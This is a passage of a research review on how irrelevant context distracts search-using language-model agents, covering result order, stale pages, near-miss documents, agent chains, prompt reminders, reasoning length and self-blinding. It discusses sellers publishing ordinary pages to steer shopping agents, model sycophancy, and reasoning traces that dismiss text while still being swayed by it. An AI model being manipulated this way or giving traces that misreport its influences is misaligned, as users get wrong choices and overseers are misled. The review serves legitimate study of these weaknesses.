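Models often search when searching can't help, which can expose them to irrelevant pages. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. The right response to these is to say that the question can't be answered or to ask what the user means.

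Nine models attempted the questions with and without a search tool. On the answerable questions, searching raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, the models correctly declined to answer about 54% of the time without search and 48% with it.

More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which held back about 61% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. For most of these models, search helped far more than it hurt.

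The harm is easier to see in the number of searches. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and stopped improving after about seven. Its record on unanswerable questions kept getting worse. To measure the waste, they divide the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones, where

cost of a response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches.

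The average cost of a correct response doubled with search, from 382 to 765.

A model that wrongly tries to answer an unanswerable question may have learned in training that a search should end with an answer, so irrelevant text isn't necessarily the cause. But noisier search results made the problem worse in the study, so the content of the results seems to matter too.

### Old pages pile up

Each search adds text to an agent's input, and unless that text is cleared, the agent still has the pages from its first search when it reads those from its tenth. In *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the most recently retrieved documents, not the older ones, were the main source of distraction for the model.

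To address this, they added a separate step that refines the context before the agent writes anything. They trained the refiner by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They also built the step into the agent's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good results. They report that this made the agent significantly more reliable and efficient.

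Removing text helps only if the filter removes the right text. In *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026), a search agent succeeded on 32.7% of tasks when it kept everything. The rate fell to 30.4% when an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model chose which paragraphs to drop, and rose to 34.9% after that model was trained to choose them. Like the agent, the untrained filter seems to have been unable to reliably tell useful paragraphs from useless ones.

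A cruder method is to hide old search results automatically. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tried this on models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. It helped most when a mid-level model worked with a good search engine. The strongest models did much worse with old results hidden, because the hidden pages included evidence they had been using. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that keeping the context shorter improved accuracy in most cases, but the agents made more tool calls and left more tasks unfinished.

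These studies measure success on hard research questions, so they don't show whether an irrelevant review would change a choice between two hotels. Some of the benefit may come simply from having less to read.

### The order of search results

The studies that follow agents through a whole search mostly use text relevant to the question, so they provide only indirect evidence about incidental context. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) wrote small collections of fictional documents for questions such as who directed an invented symposium in 2003. In each collection, three documents name the right person, two name a wrong person and fifteen or so are about something else.

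The agent can search, which returns three titles with short snippets, or open a document to read it in full. It gets three tool calls in total. The first page of results always contains one document for the right name, one for the wrong name and one neutral document. The researchers change only which of the two names comes first.

Putting the wrong name first made nine of the ten models more likely to give it as their answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with Claude Opus 5 at 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.5. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to measure the effect. In another test, the models had no tools and received all five relevant documents in full. The order made no detectable difference for nine models and changed Qwen3-Next's result by 7.5 points.

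The tests differ in how much evidence the model has as well as in whether it searches, and Xiao and Yu don't present them as a matched pair, so they don't establish that searching makes models more suggestible. An agent that searches once and opens two documents has used up its three calls, and it may have read exactly one document for each name. In that case, nothing it has read favours the right name, so the order can act as a tie-breaker. A model with all five documents can see that the right name leads by three to two.

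Some agents also stopped reading too early. When the wrong name came first, Opus 5 gave that name in 43% of the trials where it hadn't opened a document for the right name, but in none of the 58 trials where it had. More reading would probably have helped Opus 5, but MiniMax gave the wrong name 66% of the time even after opening a document for the right one.

The documents in this experiment are competing evidence, so a model should weigh them, but their order gives no information about which name is right. On the real web it might, since search engines try to put reliable pages first. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant feature of search results can change an agent's answer, but not that an irrelevant document can.

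Another part of the study comes closer to that. Xiao and Yu gave agents a made-up record of ten earlier search steps and let them continue with up to 12 calls of their own. The earlier steps had either followed a false trail or turned up only neutral documents, which mentioned neither the answer nor any of the clues leading to it. The researchers then checked whether the agents ever found the useful documents.

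The neutral record made no difference to eight of the nine models tested, which found the useful documents every time. Qwen3-Next's success rate fell from 100% to 87%. The false trail cut Qwen3-Next's rate to 23.5% and lowered seven other models' rates by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral record. Ten steps of irrelevant results therefore hardly affected where most agents looked next, but they might still influence a close decision at the end, which this test didn't measure.

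Text can also change what an agent searches for. When a user suggested a wrong name and asked the agent to check it, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries that contained the name rose from 14% to 79%. Its searches found evidence for the right answer in 20.5% of trials, down from 76%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Luna's behavior is closer to sycophancy than to an effect of passive exposure, because the suggestion came from the user. But an agent might also pick up a name from a web page and use its remaining searches to look into it. A test with a fixed prompt would not reveal this.

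### True answers to the wrong question

*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is named after a mistake in which an agent answers the question it was asked with a true answer to a related question. The paper illustrates the mistake with cases like this one. The presenters of a film award read out the wrong winner and then correct themselves. When someone asks an agent which film officially won, it finds a page that correctly states which film the presenters announced first, and gives that film as the answer.

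To test for it, they took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote each one slightly so that the correct answer changed. They then wrote documents that gave the rewritten question and its answer, and mixed these into the material the agent could find. The agent still had to answer the original question. Three models tried every question three times with the added documents and three times without.

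Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on a benchmark called XBench. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Tongyi lost 8.9 points and GPT-5 mini lost 8.5, but Gemini 3 Flash lost only 0.3.

The average effect on Gemini is small partly because it gained 9.3 points on one benchmark, where the neighbouring answer sometimes served as a useful clue. On XBench, Gemini may have done well because it rarely opened the documents. They appeared in the search results in all 100 runs examined for each model, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2.

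In every combination, some of the agents' answers matched the neighbouring question's answer (23% for GPT-5 mini on XBench, for example). Zhang and colleagues give this rate only for runs with the added documents, so the agents might have made some of these mistakes without them. The documents can also cause other errors. In one case, Tongyi had to find a compound's identification number in a chemical database, and an added document gave a molecular weight of 325.8. The agent recognised that this was not an identification number, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

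Instructing GPT-5 mini to keep the original question fixed and state exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced its rate of neighbouring answers on XBench from 20.7% to 14.3%. But its accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so many of the avoided errors must have been replaced by other errors.

By a strict reading, these documents are incidental context, because a true answer to a different question gives no valid reason to change the answer to this one. But unlike a lobby review, which doesn't look like an answer to anything, the researchers designed these documents to look like what the agent was searching for, and they occasionally contained a real clue. The results are the closest available evidence on how irrelevant documents affect agents that search, but they describe a particularly misleading kind of document.

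### Influence fades along a chain

Some systems pass work from one agent to another, so a page that the first agent reads may reach the last one only through the first agent's conclusions. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) studied this in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, using the 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials in Taiwan. For each of 32 officials, three models in turn judged whether voters should remove the official, from −1 (strongly against removal) to +1 (strongly in favour). Each model passed its judgement and a short reason to the next.

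All three models received the same background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The first model also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. Compared with a chain in which no model read the comments, its judgement moved 0.171 towards recall. The second model's judgement moved 0.105 and the third's moved 0.078, less than half the first model's shift. The models chose from seven positions a third of a point apart, so even the first model's shift averaged only about half a step.

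The later models seem to have moved partway back towards the judgement that the background material suggested to them. When a model received a judgement that differed from the one it would have reached alone, it changed that judgement 42% of the time. A model needs its own evidence to make this kind of correction, so an agent that sees only its predecessor's notes would have little basis for one.

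The later models drifted from their own evidence-based judgements by 0.021 when the agents passed on only numbers for their judgement and confidence, compared with 0.097 when they also passed on their reasons. The written reasons therefore seem to have carried most of the influence, although fewer than 5% of the first model's reasons repeated a claim from the comments.

Like the Reddit opinions about buying and renting, the comments take a side on the question, and a model could reasonably give them some weight. Comments against recall had a smaller effect on the first model, which might be due to chance. Hsu and colleagues tested only chains of three, and they caution that the shift at the end was still above zero. It is unknown whether the influence of truly incidental text would fade in the same way, but a model with its own copy of the charger specifications could at least notice that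 Aster Q2 is too weak.

### Can ordinary web pages steer an agent?

If text that contains no instructions can change a model's choice, a company might promote its product to agents by publishing pages of such text. A filter for hidden instructions would not flag these pages, and a fact-checker might find every sentence true.

Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier studies of recommendations with similar results. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) showed that manipulated web content can promote an option, and Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) showed that marketing cues can too. But if the user set no strict requirements, a changed recommendation isn't clearly a mistake. The product tasks are stronger evidence of mistakes because they have a right answer, although the researchers gave the model the reviews rather than having it search for them.

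Zhang and colleagues, in their work on neighbouring questions, suggest that sellers could publish pages that closely match what shoppers ask for but fail an important requirement, though they did not test this. To avoid spoiling the benchmarks for later researchers, they kept their documents off the public web and mixed them with real Google results in a simulation. Their experiment shows what agents do once such a page is among the candidates, but it can't show whether a search engine would rank the page highly enough for an agent to see it.

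For an actual shopper, the added risk from one page is roughly

chance that the search returns the page × chance that the agent reads it × increase in wrong choices once it has.

In the product tasks, praise for the wrong product increased wrong choices by about 19 percentage points. If the page appears in one search out of ten and the agent opens it half the time, the added risk of a wrong choice would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 19, or about one percentage point. If reviews lose as much of their effect in tool responses as the reports did, the added risk would be closer to a third of a point. A single shopper would not notice this, but a seller whose product comes up in a million searches would gain several thousand sales.

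The first two numbers in this example are invented, and the third comes from tests of open-weight models on short prompts. None of these studies measured all three for the same agent. Controlled tests have shown that irrelevant reviews can cause wrong choices and that true but off-target pages can mislead agents that search. We can plausibly infer from those results that someone could use ordinary web pages to steer real purchases, but the size of that effect is unknown.

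## What reduces the effect, and what only appears to?

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be careful with what it reads, which takes a minute and requires no other change to the system. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the caution tasks with the five open-weight models, using the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically." They tested it both in the standing instruction and at the start of the message containing the task, then averaged the results.

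### A reminder to be critical

With the reminder, negative reports lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 8.85 percentage points, 37% less than the 14.08 points without it. The effect of positive reports grew slightly, from 21.54 to 22.86 points. The 5.23-point improvement for negative reports may be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 9.84 points, but the p-value after Holm's correction is 0.067, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

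The reminder looks less useful once we see the rates of less cautious choices behind these effects.

| Condition | Without the reminder (%) | With the reminder (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 42.67 | 34.21 | −8.46 |
| Negative report | 28.59 | 25.36 | −3.23 |
| Positive report | 64.21 | 57.07 | −7.14 |

The reminder made the models more cautious whether or not they had read a report. For negative reports, the change in the choice rate equals the change in the no-context rate plus the change in the effect:

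−3.23 = −8.46 + 5.23.

With the reminder, the models' rate after negative reports fell from 28.59% to 25.36%. If the reminder had helped them disregard the bad news, that rate should have risen towards 42.67%. The gap between the two conditions narrowed because the no-context rate fell by more.

Zheng and colleagues warn that such a result can be mistaken for better use of information. They call this risk baseline-induced pseudo-robustness, meaning that the model appears more stable only because its no-context answers changed. Suppose, for example, that a reminder made a model choose the cautious option every time. Its rate of less cautious choices would be zero in all three conditions, so every exposure effect would also be zero, and the model would look perfectly stable even though it had stopped weighing the options.

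The change in the no-context rate is odd because that condition contains no external information to evaluate, so the reminder gives no reason to fold ten sets of cards before the other seventy. The models may interpret "critically" as a hint that the developer wants careful choices in general. Whatever the reason, the reminder has an exposure effect of its own.

Part of the improvement remains after allowing for the lower starting rate with the reminder. Negative reports removed 33% of the less cautious choices without the reminder and 26% with it, an improvement of about a fifth rather than 37%. We can also compare the two versions of the report directly, without the no-context condition, as with the opposing Reddit opinions. The gap between them fell from 35.6 points to 31.7, a reduction of only 11%.

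The same problem affects the choice of where to put the reminder. Putting it in the task message reduced the effect of negative reports by 7.26 points, compared with 3.19 points for the standing instruction. But it also lowered the no-context rate by 12.31 points, compared with 4.61 for the standing instruction. A developer who looked only at the effects would choose the task message, even though the larger reduction may only reflect that this placement makes models more cautious.

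The results for individual models follow this pattern too. Qwen3-30B-A3B seemed to benefit most, as its response to negative reports fell from 31.4 points to 19.1. However, its no-context rate had dropped by 12.8 points, while its rate after negative reports had hardly changed. Gemma's no-context rate dropped by only 4.8 points, and the reminder did not reduce its response. This pattern is partly automatic, because the effect is calculated from the no-context rate.

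### A reminder to be objective

For the Reddit opinions, Zheng and colleagues ended the task with "Please remain objective when answering this question." This reduced the difference between the two opposing opinions in all three topics.

| Topic | Difference without the reminder (points) | With the reminder (points) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55.5 | 46.5 | 16.3 |
| Energy | 39.9 | 32.1 | 19.5 |
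| Work | 27.8 | 23.7 | 15.0 |

This measure leaves out the no-context condition, so the models did respond less to the opinions, but at least four fifths of the original influence remained. The averages also hide large differences between models. In the housing tasks, Gemma's difference fell from 55.4 to 38.8 points, while Llama's stayed between 66 and 67.

Reminders have had mixed results on tasks with right answers. In the moral dilemmas, a reminder helped Qwen3-4B but not Llama. When either choice is defensible, a model that responds less to an opinion doesn't necessarily give better advice.

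### Does it help to reason first?

In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which should give it a chance to notice that a report has little to do with the question. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B on the caution tasks, using one prompt format and both option orders. The table shows how often the model chose the less cautious option.

| Condition | Without thinking (%) | With thinking (%) |
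|---|---|---|
| No report | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| Negative report | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Positive report | 70.6 | 88.1 |

Thinking increased the effect of positive reports from 31.3 to 54.8 points. The effect of negative reports grew from 24.4 to 30.2 points, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.387).

Here the lower no-context rate probably makes thinking look better than it is. With thinking, the rate could fall by at most 33.3 points, and negative reports cut it by 91%. Without thinking, the rate started higher, and they cut it by 62%. Comparing the two versions of the report directly avoids this difference in starting rates, and the gap between them grew from 55.6 points without thinking to 85 with it.

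The researchers also read 48 of the model's reasoning traces, one for each combination of task and report version. In all 48, the model used the report to support the recommended action. In 25, it did so even after acknowledging a weakness in the evidence, for example that it showed only a correlation or might not apply elsewhere. In a task about a second proofread, the model noted that the report suggested a correlation and set no strict rule. It then recommended publishing after one proofread because similar publications had needed few corrections.

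That may be fair reasoning, because the report in this example was about proofreading small publications. It is much closer to the question than an insurer's report on machine alignment is to folding cards. The model made a clearer mistake in another trace, where it had to decide whether to check a position again before adding it to an organisation chart. It asserted that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the anonymous organisations in the report. Nothing in the input established this. The model chose to check again, but it had made the same choice without a report, so the false connection appeared in the justification without changing the decision.

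The 48 traces were not a random sample, and written reasoning may not reflect what caused the answer. In one trace, the model recommended option B but then answered A.

### Reasoning on questions with right answers

Reasoning had the opposite effect in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where models answered benchmark questions after long passages of pseudo-words. The default prompt asked GPT-4.1 for an answer with a brief explanation. When the prompt asked it to think step by step instead, its answers became more accurate and more stable. Arrows in the table run from the default prompt to the step-by-step one. The table gives accuracy without pseudo-words, and INS and WTD in percentage points.

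| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 → 81.2 | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.3 → 64.1 | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 → 4.6 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.4 → 32.2 | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks both with and without the pseudo-words, so this is not pseudo-robustness. WTD fell less on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. Working step by step can reveal a mistake in a calculation, but it is less likely to recover a forgotten fact.

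Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both INS and WTD on MMLU-Pro, and accuracy without pseudo-words rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. At low effort, the model wrote only about 130 tokens of reasoning on average. Higher settings brought smaller gains in accuracy, and going from medium to high did not reduce WTD further. High effort largely eliminated calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

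Reasoning helped here but not in the caution tasks, possibly because pseudo-words contain nothing a model could use in its reasoning, while a report about failed procedures supplies reasons for caution. Nobody has tested this explanation. The greeting-card task describes the situation in a single sentence, so a model that has to write a justification has little to use besides the report and is likely to draw on it.

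But meaning can't be the whole explanation, because the unpleasant stories before moral dilemmas were also meaningful, and reasoning removed most of their effect on Qwen3-4B. In those dilemmas, one action was clearly better. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when the model can work out the answer from the question, as it can in arithmetic but not in the caution tasks. If so, reasoning should also help in the product tasks.

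### Irrelevant text can shorten the reasoning

Reasoning can help only if the model does enough of it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, alone or after long extracts from Shakespeare's plays. All five models reasoned for less time and solved fewer problems after the extracts.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | After Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | After Shakespeare |
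|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Shorter reasoning did not always reduce accuracy much. The largest cut in reasoning length in the study was 74%, for Gemini on graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same conversation, yet its accuracy fell by less than a point. When two of the models were examined more closely on 30 of the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones, where a second check is more likely to matter.

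When irrelevant text is added, the model mostly cuts the checking it does after reaching a first possible answer. On a set of easier mathematics problems, adding Shakespeare to the input made Qwen3-32B reach that answer 12% sooner, but shortened the reasoning that followed by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The partial solutions were the same, so the added text itself must have made the model less likely to check further. The model also reported more confidence in identical partial solutions when the irrelevant text was present.

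The reasoning traces showed no sign of this influence. Where Qwen3-32B mentioned Shakespeare, it briefly dismissed the text as irrelevant. Someone who reads a trace to check for outside influence may therefore see the model dismiss the text and not realize that it stopped checking its work too soon. In the caution tasks, the same model used the report in all 48 traces. This fits the idea that models treat usable and useless text differently when they reason, but a mathematics problem and a decision about greeting cards differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

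Rodionov and colleagues tried three remedies. One of them, a prompt demanding maximum effort, raised accuracy after Shakespeare text by about three points for Qwen3.5 and four for Gemma, but lowered it by two for GPT-OSS. The models' reasoning still got shorter.

The second remedy was to add "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of the reasoning. This helped both models more when the researchers removed the Shakespeare text before the check. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the text and to 71.8% without it, close to the 72.7% it achieved on the problems alone. Qwen3.5 gained less, rising from 67.8% to 68.5% with the text and to 69.3% without it. Even with the text removed, it still made most of the mistakes it had made before the check.

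Finally, they trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text added. Yoran and colleagues had already shown that training can make models less vulnerable to irrelevant passages. Here, training restored the length of the model's reasoning almost completely but barely improved its accuracy. After a long series of unrelated exchanges, the trained model wrote 2,606 tokens of reasoning, up from 1,611 before training, but its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%. It scored 96.1% without added text. Measuring only the length would therefore wrongly suggest that training had nearly solved the problem.

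### Asking a copy that has not seen the text

Another approach is to put the question to a second copy of the model that never reads the unwanted information. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 scenarios that require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each scenario appeared with every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and once with neither race nor gender. The model's response to the last version is the blinded answer, which shows what it would decide without knowing the person's race or gender.

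The researchers measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes", then calculated its average distance from the blinded answer. They used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, both several generations old.

| What the model was told | Distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
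| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only this redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 means including the person's race and gender changed the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 3.8. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they all moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. In the last row, the model had a version of the scenario without race or gender, but the original was still earlier in the conversation. The differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were further from the blinded ones than with no instruction.

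Part of this distance may come from the instructions themselves. Both models said "yes" more readily when told to ignore race and gender. Similarly, the instruction to "evaluate it critically" made models more cautious in general. The blinded answers seem to have come from prompts without these instructions. If so, the distance combines the general shift toward "yes" with any remaining influence of race and gender.

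Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool that could send a question to a fresh copy of itself. The copy sees only what the first model sends, so anything left out can't influence it. But when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called the tool in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of those calls and GPT-4.1 in 33%. Sometimes a model sent the redacted scenario without the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

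The researchers therefore supplied a correctly redacted call and the copy's answer, and let the first model decide. Both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. Their decisions were closer to their blinded decisions than when they had no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

The first model can still overrule its copy. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The call and its answer are on record, so someone can at least see when the model overrules its copy. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic did worse, shifting GPT-4.1 from favouring the user to favouring the other person.

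Blinding requires someone to know what to hide. Race and gender are easy to specify in advance, but the irrelevant parts of search results are different every time. Hiding the guest review from the hotel search would remove the praise for the lobby, but also any remark that the hotel had refunded a cancelled booking. Christian and Mazor also point out that knowing certain facts can make a decision fairer. Masking attention heads has the same limitation.

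### Organising the evidence

A system can make the useful evidence easier to use instead of hiding text. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) studied what models do when two sources disagree. Each source had a record of how often its earlier reports proved correct. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices followed the source that now had the better record.

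Models can identify the more reliable source and still not base their choices on reliability. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records did not change its choices. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both identified it every time, but the swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and moved GPT-5.4's by only 6.3 points. An irrelevant feature can also influence choices more than a relevant one. Changing the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, while swapping the records moved them by 0.7.

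To change this behaviour in three Qwen models, the researchers restated the facts, arranged them in structured records, or added to those records a rule for weighing the facts. None of these changes introduced new evidence, and they used matched sham material to control for the extra text. Restating the facts made the two models with 27 billion parameters respond more to the sources' past reliability. Adding the rule to the structured records increased that response by a further 39.2 points in one and 47.2 in the other. The third model, with 9 billion parameters, instead changed how much weight it gave to whether two reports came from the same original observation.

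All three models still answered correctly every time a trusted record settled the question, so the changes did not make them ignore decisive evidence. The unsettled disputes have no right answer, so we can only presume that a larger response to past reliability is an improvement.

A rule can also give one kind of evidence too much weight. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record in the swap test, but whether reports were independent changed its choices by only 0.7 points. A model that puts good records above everything else might count three reliable sources as separate evidence when they are all repeating one mistaken observation. Zhang and colleagues tested evidence that bears on the question, so their results don't show whether a structured record would weaken the effect of a lobby review.

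### Gathering facts first and deciding afterwards

Zheng and colleagues propose combining a fresh context with an organised record of the evidence, but they have not tested this design. In the hotel search, a first call to the model would extract from the web pages only the facts that the user's criterion requires, with the source of each one. A second call would receive the criterion and these facts, without the praise for the lobby, and choose a hotel.

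The first call still reads everything, so the review could influence which facts it records. If the first call leaves out the cancellation terms, the second will choose Hotel B because it is cheaper, and nothing in its input will reveal the mistake. Other experiments also give reason for concern. An untrained filter made one search agent less successful, although Xue and colleagues improved another agent by training a separate step to refine its context. In Hsu and colleagues' chains of agents, comments that only the first model had read still influenced the last model.

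A rough calculation shows how reliable the first step would have to be. In the product tasks, reviews raised the average error rate from 9.09% to 19.91%. Suppose that the first step spoils a share f of the decisions, and each spoiled decision ends in the wrong choice. The rest have the same error rate as without reviews. The total error rate is then

f + (1 − f) × 9.09%.

This stays below 19.91% as long as f is below about 11.9%. Extracting four specifications from a product page should meet that limit, but extracting cancellation terms spread over several pages may not. The calculation also assumes that every search returns distracting reviews. When a search returns none, the extra step can only add errors.

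When the criterion is as clear as the shopper's, a short program may be able to replace the second call. It can discard every charger below 65 watts and sort the rest by price, and no review can influence it. Separating the steps is harder when there is no fixed criterion. The first call would have to decide whether an insurer's report on failed procedures is relevant to folding greeting cards, which is the judgement that separating the steps was meant to avoid.

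### What a fair test of a remedy would measure

A remedy should improve decisions, so researchers should test it on tasks with right answers and report correctness both with and without the added text. Even on such tasks, the exposure effect alone can be misleading. Suppose a new prompt lowers the error rate from 20% to 15% when reviews are present but raises it from 9% to 15% when they are not. The exposure effect has disappeared, but the prompt reduces total errors only if more than about 55% of decisions involve reviews.

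A good remedy doesn't have to restore the answers the model gave without added text, because some were wrong and step-by-step reasoning corrected a number of them. Results for individual questions also matter, because gains on some can hide serious losses on others.

The test must also include evidence that should change the answer. Suppose one version of the hotel search adds the lobby review, and another adds a notice from Hotel B's booking page saying that all its rooms now come with free cancellation. The table compares two simple models, one that ignores all retrieved text and one that picks whichever hotel the text is about.

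| Added text | Correct choice | Ignores the text | Follows the mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Praise for Hotel B's lobby | A | A | B |
| Hotel B now offers free cancellation | B | A | B |

Each model makes one mistake. A test with only the first two rows would give the first model a perfect score, even though its user would pay more for Hotel A after Hotel B became the better choice. None of the experiments on reminders, reasoning or blinding included a case like the third row.
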